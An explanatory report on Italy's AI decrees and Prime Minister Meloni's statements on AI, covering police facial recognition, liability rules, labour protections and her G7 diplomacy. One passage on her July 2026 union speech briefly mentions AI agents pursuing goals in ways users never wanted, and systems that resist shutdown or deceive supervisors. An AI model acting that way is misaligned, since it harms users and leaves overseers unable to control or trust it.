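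The first decree gives AgID, ACN and the other regulators their detailed powers. It sets lower maximum fines than the EU AI Act allows. It also brings forward regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under supervision, with priority for small firms and start-ups, and adds AI to school civics lessons and to the compulsory training of doctors and other professionals. The June plan included €100 million for training teachers, partly to help them protect pupils from digital addiction and manipulation.

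An employer may not hire, discipline or dismiss someone based on an automated decision alone. A person with the authority to decide must make the decision, and a dismissal that breaks this rule is void. Workers can also ask for an explanation that states how far an AI system influenced the decision.

The government narrowed this protection before final approval. ANCE reports that searching for and selecting candidates no longer counts as a final hiring decision, even when it excludes someone from the next stage. Software could therefore reject applicants at the first stage, where many are eliminated, without breaking this rule. Other rules on AI and personal data still apply.

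Two other changes concerned the regulators. Garante Privacy (2026) gave its opinion on the draft on 29 July, and six days later the cabinet approved a version that spelled out the authority's powers over police, migration and border systems. The June communiqué had also mentioned justice and democracy, but the August summary does not. The government also updated the decree to match a new EU regulation, which Casalini, Stringhi and Zampone (2026), in *Osservatorio 2 2026*, identify as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This regulation simplifies how countries and companies apply the EU AI Act.

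#### Police use and liability

The second decree would let police use facial recognition and similar tools in two situations. The first is live identification in public places, to prevent a specific and serious threat or to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking. Police need permission from a judicial authority. The permission must name the people sought and the area, and it lasts up to 15 days unless renewed. In urgent cases, police can start before getting permission, but they must stop and delete the data if it is not granted.

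The second situation is after a crime, when police may compare existing surveillance footage with images of suspects. They need objective evidence before they start, and they may not make a harmful decision based only on the software's result. Systems keep the data for seven days and a record of each use for five years. Piantedosi promised there would be no "Big Brother". The written limits are fairly strict, but their effect will depend largely on how often judges refuse and how closely the Garante checks the records.

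Under the liability rules, people harmed by an AI system could see its technical documentation, sue in a court near their home and claim directly from the insurer. Courts could also presume that the system caused the damage, which victims rarely have the knowledge to prove. The European Commission had proposed similar rules for the whole EU but withdrew them.

A new article of the criminal code, 437-bis, would punish people who fail to adopt or who tamper with safety measures for a high-risk AI system, if this puts lives, public safety or national security in real danger. Negligence would be punishable only if it is gross. Companies could be liable as well as individuals.

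### A worked case

The EU AI Act bans employers from using software to infer employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A warehouse worker in Bologna who discovers her employer doing this can complain to ACN, the market surveillance authority in this case, which can inspect the company, order it to stop and impose a fine. Because the software also processes personal data, she can complain to the Garante at the same time.

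The answer would be the same if the employee worked for a bank, because monitoring staff is not a financial service. The Bank of Italy oversees only high-risk systems directly linked to financial services, such as those that assess loan applicants.

Under the 2021 decree-law that created ACN, the prime minister appoints its director general after a cabinet resolution and can also dismiss them. Meloni appointed Bruno Frattasi, a senior interior ministry official, in March 2023 after the first director resigned. She also has a say over some of the independent regulators. On 4 August 2026, at the meeting that approved the AI decrees, the cabinet chose Guido Stazi to head CONSOB on her proposal, though CONSOB's members serve fixed terms. She has less influence over the Garante, because Parliament elects all four of its members.

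## What has Meloni herself done and said on AI?

Since 2023 Meloni has argued that AI could replace skilled workers, make it hard to tell what is true and concentrate wealth in a few hands, and that these risks require global rules. Her own work on AI has been mainly diplomatic. She made AI a priority of Italy's 2024 G7 presidency and brought Pope Francis to the summit to speak about it. At home she co-presented the AI bill and chaired the ministers' committee on digital policy, but left most of the detailed work to her undersecretaries.

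### When she took up the subject

AI does not seem to have been one of Meloni's themes before 2023. In her first programme speech as prime minister, in October 2022, she called for technological sovereignty, a national cloud and cybersecurity in the passage on digital policy that MOW quotes. The first big Italian decision on AI during her premiership came from the data protection authority, the Garante, rather than from her. In spring 2023 it temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' personal data (Razzante, 2023, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*).

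The earliest attempt to raise AI that Meloni has cited was at a Council of Europe summit in Reykjavík on 16 May 2023, where she joined a roundtable on new human rights challenges, according to the Italian Government's *President Meloni attends 4th Council of Europe Summit* (2023). Decode39's *Meloni calls for global AI governance ahead of Rome-led G-7* reports that she described this attempt, and another at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, in a television interview that July. She said she wanted to avoid repeating "the mistake we made with globalisation", which was to let things go and then run after them.

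She also consulted well-known people in technology and diplomacy. AI was on the agenda when she met Elon Musk at Palazzo Chigi on 15 June 2023, according to La Voce di New York (2023). She later said that Musk had "not helped to reassure me". She also discussed AI with the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and, in January 2024, Bill Gates. Benanti, by then head of the commission on AI and journalism, attended the Gates meeting.

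In November 2023 she was the only prime minister from an EU country at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, according to Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead*. She told her British host, Rishi Sunak, that AI would be a central theme of Italy's G7 presidency.

### The argument of March 2024

Meloni set out her case in a video message on 12 March 2024 to a conference that Butti's department had organised with AgID. The government published it in English as *President Meloni’s video message to the event ‘L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia’* (2024). Her reasoning runs roughly like this:

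1. Earlier machines mainly replaced physical work, which let people move into conceptual and organisational jobs.
2. AI can replace the intellect, the one thing that had always kept machines from replacing people.
3. Highly skilled workers are therefore at risk too, and may have no better kind of work to move into.
4. AI should develop within ethical rules centred on people, and Italy should find its own way to develop and govern it.

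Meloni only implied the third step in the March message. She spelled it out two months later in *President Meloni’s video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), warning that more and more workers could become "useless" and that the middle classes "could disappear". She had already made the core of this argument, in much of the same wording, in September 2023 in *Prime Minister Meloni’s speech at the 78th United Nations General Assembly* (2023).

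Her first premise is too simple. Computers took over much of the work of calculation, filing and bookkeeping long before today's AI, and office employment still grew. But those programs did narrow tasks, and a system that can do most of a professional's job would leave that person with much less other work to turn to. Her second premise matters more, and it looks stronger now than it did in 2024.

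The argument from job losses to ethical rules is weaker. Rules can stop an employer from using AI unfairly, but the employer can still replace workers with a fair and lawful system that is cheaper. If mass unemployment is the main danger, then training, taxes and welfare matter at least as much. Meloni has partly accepted this. In a later message to a conference on AI and work, she named skills as the government's first line of action, followed by job quality and then regulation, according to 9colonne.

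In March 2024, the "Italian way" meant support for research and Italian firms, including the €1 billion investment promise. Terzogiornale, an Italian online magazine, called the prime minister's announcement bombastic and argued that a country of Italy's size could not challenge Silicon Valley by backing national champions. It cited Mistral, a French AI start-up, as little more than a Microsoft subsidiary. That was an exaggeration, since Microsoft had taken only a small stake, but the point about scale was sound, and Meloni has since conceded much of it.

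### The 2024 G7 presidency

Meloni gave two main reasons for putting AI before the G7 leaders: the threat to jobs and the middle class, and geopolitical risk. In the Seoul message she said that races for technological advantage, and gaps between those who have it and those who lag behind, can lead to tensions and even conflict. The G7 also had work to continue from Japan's presidency in 2023, when it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies.

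Butti chaired the ministers' sessions in March 2024 that led to a declaration on the ethical use of AI in the public sector, according to Espansione TV (2024). Meloni concentrated on the leaders' summit. On 26 April she announced that Pope Francis would attend the session on AI and that she would present the Rome Call for AI Ethics to the other leaders, according to ANSA's *Pope at G7 AI session says Meloni* (2024). The Rome Call is a set of principles that the Vatican promotes and Benanti helped to write.

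The Pope spoke on 14 June at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Puglia, and became the first pontiff to take part in a G7 summit. In the text that Il Corriere del Giorno (2024) published, he said that AI could widen access to knowledge, speed up research and take over exhausting work, but that it could also increase injustice between rich and poor countries and between social classes. He asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but the leaders' final text did not include a ban.

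Meloni introduced him briefly and left the arguments about AI to him. ANSA (2024) reported that she afterwards called his words "clearly an inspiration for each of us". The leaders then continued without the press.

The final communiqué committed the G7 to fairly modest steps, none of them legally binding. The leaders asked their labour ministers to write the action plan on AI at work that Meloni had announced in her Seoul message. They also backed a system for monitoring how companies apply the Hiroshima code. The labour ministers adopted the plan in Cagliari in September 2024, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began collecting reports from companies in February 2025.

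At the United Nations that September, after the summit, Meloni again called for global governance of AI, which she said should reconcile innovation with rights, jobs, intellectual property and democracy, according to Viory's *'Progress is no longer meant to optimise human capacities but replace them'* (2024).

### The speeches of summer 2026

On 11 June 2026, the day after her cabinet gave preliminary approval to the two AI decrees, Meloni responded in the Senate to a remark about AI by Matteo Renzi, a former prime minister who leads the opposition party Italia Viva. "We have done something more than talk about it," she said, pointing to the decrees. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that she said democracy is "at risk" in a world where people cannot tell true from false. She also worried about professionals, whom she called part of the backbone of the Italian system.

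#### Evian

Days later she raised the same concerns at the G7 summit in Evian, France. The leaders discussed AI with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the final day, according to Telecom Live's *Inside G7 Summit’s AI talks*. Her speech reached a wider Italian audience only on 14 September, when the newspaper La Stampa printed it.

She opened the speech with an experiment meant to show how hard it has become to tell a human from a machine. Secolo d'Italia's *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette al muro le big tech* (2026) lists her three main concerns as employment, responsibility for autonomous agents, and digital identity. Spadaro's *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette in guardia* (2026) presents the speech as a defence of "human sovereignty", which is close to her earlier demand that AI stay "human-controlled".

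Her most specific proposals were for binding global standards for tracing AI-generated content and for systems that can certify a person's digital identity. She also said there was a duty to protect people's dignity from deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

In the speech, Meloni also addressed the objection that regulation would cost the West its technological lead. She doubted that the lead would last even without regulation. She asked whether, if AI is above all "a multiplier of data", authoritarian regimes might end up with more of it because they have no privacy rules to respect. Rossi (2026), in *AI, l’avvertimento di Meloni. Difesa della persona con regole globali*, considers this one of the most significant passages.

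This reply can also support the other side, because someone who wants fewer rules could say that democracies should loosen their privacy laws to keep up. Data is only one source of strength in AI. Rossi points out that control over the whole range of technology behind AI and the power to set standards also matter. And if authoritarian governments do gain from having no rules, they have little reason to accept global ones.

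#### Who answers for an AI agent?

Meloni explained her concern about AI agents most fully on 2 July, at the national congress of the trade union UIL in Padua. She said AI was moving from tools that answer commands to agents that plan and act with growing autonomy. These agents keep working towards a goal after the user stops giving instructions, and can involve other agents. She asked whether the person who gave the command, the platform or the programmer is to blame if they cause harm. "Today nobody is able to give an answer," she said, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. She added that she had put the question to the heads of the main AI companies and to her G7 counterparts.

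Her government had offered part of an answer three weeks earlier in its draft liability rules. The rules would make it easier for victims to win compensation, but would not settle every dispute over how to divide the blame among the companies involved.

This speech is also the closest she comes to warning that AI could escape human control. She said that an agent has only the limits someone has specified. Researchers who study loss of control worry about the same thing, because a system can pursue its goal in ways its user never wanted. But Meloni drew a legal conclusion about who should pay for the damage, and did not discuss systems that resist being switched off or deceive their supervisors.

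In a television message on the Canale 5 programme *Forum* on 9 September, Meloni described a "crossroads" between innovation that serves people and innovation that ends up conditioning them. She listed dangers to rights, democracy and work. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor quotes her as saying that AI could sweep away "tens of millions of jobs" and concentrate wealth in a few hands. She gave no source or time frame for the jobs figure.

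### The "Italian way" in October 2026

Her latest reported remarks, made on 12 October to Assolombarda, the business association of the Milan area, were more optimistic and focused more on industry. She said Italy should not chase others "on their own ground" and admitted that the contest over large general-purpose models was for now taking place elsewhere. She saw Italy's chance in "physical AI", meaning AI built into robots, machines and production lines, as Zapponini (2026) reported in *Governance e investimenti, la via italiana per l'AI secondo Meloni*.

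Meloni argued that physical AI needs sensors, mechatronics and decades of factory experience as well as algorithms, and that Italy is one of the world's main producers of industrial machinery. This is a better case for an Italian approach to AI than the one she made in 2024, because it starts from something Italian companies already do well. But those companies would still depend on foreign firms if their machines ran on foreign AI models.

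She also announced that she and the economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, were working on a tax incentive in the budget law for companies that invest in software through cloud contracts. At present, some of the benefit would probably go to the large American cloud providers.

Five days later, in a video message to the AI.DEA forum in Varignana, near Bologna, she repeated that AI should help people and businesses without replacing them, according to Zazoom's *Meloni indica la via italiana all’Intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Zazoom's *Meloni* (2026) describes the aim as a national strategy that combines innovation and growth with human dignity. Neither report mentions new funding or a new law. Butti's committee is updating the national strategy.

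### How her words compare with her government's acts

| Risk she names | What her government has done | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Banned dismissals based on an automated decision alone, funded training and set up an observatory on AI at work | Employers can still cut jobs because AI is cheaper |
| Truth and democracy | Made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes | Global standards for tracing AI content |
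| Concentrated wealth | Put public money into Italian start-ups | How to share the gains more widely |
| Harm caused by AI agents | Drafted rules that help victims claim compensation | How to divide blame among companies |

Her government has acted on most of the risks she talks about, and her defenders can fairly say that few leaders have raised them for as long. Euronews' *Dibattito sui limiti dell'AI* (2026) notes that she called for global rules in June, before a warning from Anthropic brought the subject back into the news in September. According to Il Sussidiario, Butti also credits her with choosing an ordinary bill for the AI law because she wanted a real debate in Parliament. The cabinet approved that bill on 23 April 2024 (*Monthly Report 05/2024, No. 2*, 2024).

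The biggest gap between what Meloni has said about AI and what her government has done is on concentrated wealth. She has warned about it since her UN speech in 2023, but neither the AI law nor its decrees do much to spread the gains. Investment in Italian start-ups might keep some of the profits in the country, but it would not necessarily help workers who lose their jobs.

#### The EU and the United States

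Meloni has generally presented Italian rules as an addition to EU law. In its programme for the 2024 European election, her party called for EU funding for a common AI research centre, according to L'Indipendente's *Speciale elezioni europee 2024* (2024). Her proposal on tracing AI content is also close to EU policy, since the EU AI Act already requires companies to mark such content in a way software can detect.

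Her government was less keen on strict rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2023, the month she went to Bletchley Park, Italy joined France and Germany in proposing that these companies follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, Reuters reported. That proposal is hard to reconcile with her statement at the UN two months earlier that AI must not become a "free zone without rules". The final EU AI Act included binding obligations for these companies anyway.

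Meloni has spoken carefully about the United States. Rossi contrasts Meloni's appeal with President Trump's push to win the technological race with China. In her reply to the argument about the West's lead, she in effect criticized that approach, though she framed the criticism as a question about authoritarian regimes. Binding global standards would need both Washington and Beijing to agree, and China is not in the G7, where she has made her case most often.
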